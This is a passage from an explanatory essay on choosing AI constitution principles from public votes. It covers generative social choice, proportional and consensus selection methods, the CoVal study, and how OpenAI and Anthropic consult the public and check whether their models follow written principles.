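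The method requires each person to vote on more statements than the slate will contain. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI voted on about 38 statements each, so the method could not have selected 75 principles from their votes. A developer would have to ask each person for far more votes, choose a shorter constitution, or predict the missing votes and give up the guarantee.

### Statements that a model writes

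The best statement for a group may be one that nobody has submitted. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) therefore use a language model to draft statements and to predict how each participant would rate them. To choose five statements for 100 people, the procedure looks for a statement that 20 of them would all rate as highly as possible, adds it to the slate, sets aside the 20 people who would rate it highest, and repeats with the rest.

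If the drafts and predictions are perfect, the slate satisfies balanced justified representation. The procedure assigns an equal number of people to each statement. If a group is large enough to deserve a statement, there is none that all its members rate at or above a given level while all rating their assigned statements below it. This holds for every level at once, so the developer doesn't have to choose an approval threshold.

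In August 2024 the researchers tried this on opinions about abortion. A sample of 100 US residents explained their views in writing and rated five example statements. GPT-4o drafted the slate and predicted ratings, with an average error of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. Three of the five final statements clearly favored abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but support for legal access in cases of special hardship.

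A second sample of 100 people then rated the statements. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating, and 84 people said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When GPT-4o wrote all five statements from the same written opinions in response to a single prompt, the figure was 78, so the full procedure added only a modest improvement.

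In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) allow for imperfect predictions and limit the total number of words instead of the number of statements. If predicted ratings can be off by one point and the drafting is perfect, the guarantee weakens by two points on the rating scale, and no method can guarantee a smaller loss. They tested their system on three sets of drug reviews and one Polis discussion about improving a city. It scored 3.39 to 3.87 on a six-point scale, and the best alternative for each dataset scored 3.06 to 3.28. But GPT-4o supplied these ratings too, so the results don't show how well the slates represented real people. Neither study trained a model on the statements.

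### Common ground or a share for everyone

Group-aware consensus makes it hard to adopt a principle that one opinion group rejects. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI disagreed about two statements, one that the AI should put the common good above individual rights and one that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare, and the researchers left both out. A starting statement about prioritizing the needs of marginalized communities is also missing from the final constitution. But consensus can preserve a minority's concerns if others don't object to them, as with the principle about people with disabilities.

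*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a form of majority rule. The score protects a minority only if it is concentrated in one opinion group. Suppose a tenth of participants reject a statement that everyone else accepts. If they are spread evenly across the two groups, the statement scores 0.81 and passes easily. If they all belong to the smaller group, agreement there falls to about 72% and the statement just misses the cutoff.

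Proportional selection still favors consensus principles when there are enough of them to fill the slate. Suppose 100 people choose ten principles from a list, and everyone approves the same ten or more. PAV then selects only universally approved principles, because a principle that only 60 people approve would always add less to the slate's total score. Now suppose everyone agrees on only three principles, and 60 people also approve one set of principles while the other 40 approve a different set. PAV gives five of the remaining seven places to the larger group and two to the smaller. Group-aware consensus gives all these contested principles a score of zero if its opinion groups match the two sides.

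Neither method accounts for which principles people care about most. Someone may approve ten harmless platitudes but care only about an eleventh principle, which PAV could leave out because that person already appears well represented. Fish and colleagues warn that letting several statements jointly represent a person would produce vague, inoffensive slates, so they assign each person to one statement that should express their whole view. For a constitution, a developer could ask participants to mark the few principles that matter most to them.

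Even if a constitution weights contested principles in proportion to their public support, training can produce a policy that almost never gives the minority's response. Suppose an AI judge picks one of two principles at random for each comparison, with probabilities of 90% and 10% to match their support. When the principles disagree about a pair of responses, the fitted reward favors the majority's response, and training with $\beta=5$ multiplies that response's odds over the minority's by about 59,000. To preserve the 90/10 split, the developer would need separate reward models or a fair lottery over responses.

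Principles that people agree on can still conflict. Under the public constitution, the model should go along with questions "without filter" but also be the least toxic and least scary. Huang and colleagues left such tradeoffs to the model, but say people should have much more input into them.

OpenAI researchers ran the closest test of what a developer loses by leaving out contested principles. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rate what responses to particular prompts should do or avoid, on a scale from −10 to 10, and let them add their own criteria. The full set has about 15 criteria per prompt, some contradictory. A shorter set keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the shorter set omits both one person's request for relevant Islamic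 context and a criterion against religious commentary unless the user asked for it.

The researchers then had 982 people rank new responses to 140 prompts. The full criteria agreed with the crowd's average ranking on 75% of response pairs, and the shorter set agreed on 76%. Leaving out the conflicts therefore did not make predictions of the average ranking less accurate. But an average ranking hides minority views, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter set often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants. To find out what minorities lose, researchers would have to compare how well each set predicts the rankings of the worst-served group.

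### What laboratories do with public input

In the processes OpenAI and Anthropic have published, each company consults people outside it but decides for itself what its written principles say. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on the survey that also supplied the data for CoVal. Participants ranked four responses to each prompt, and an AI model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

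Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company used only preferences that participants broadly shared and left disagreements among participants to later research. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in such methods.

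Anthropic's current constitution for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is a long explanation of the company's intentions, not a list of one-line principles that people could easily vote on. It thanks external reviewers for their feedback. Anthropic has also begun talks with philosophers, clergy, lawyers and others that it hopes might inform the document. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the California Law Review, objects that such a thorough text appears to settle questions that should remain open to public debate, and that Anthropic alone decides the answers.

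Laboratories have made more progress in checking whether models follow written principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated how closely a model trained by Constitutional AI follows any principle in its constitution. OpenAI has since tested its models against the Model Spec and found that GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Part of the rise is unsurprising because the Model Spec changed after OpenAI had trained the older models. The same kind of test could show whether a model follows principles the public chose, but participants would still have to judge whether its responses are what they had in mind when they voted.
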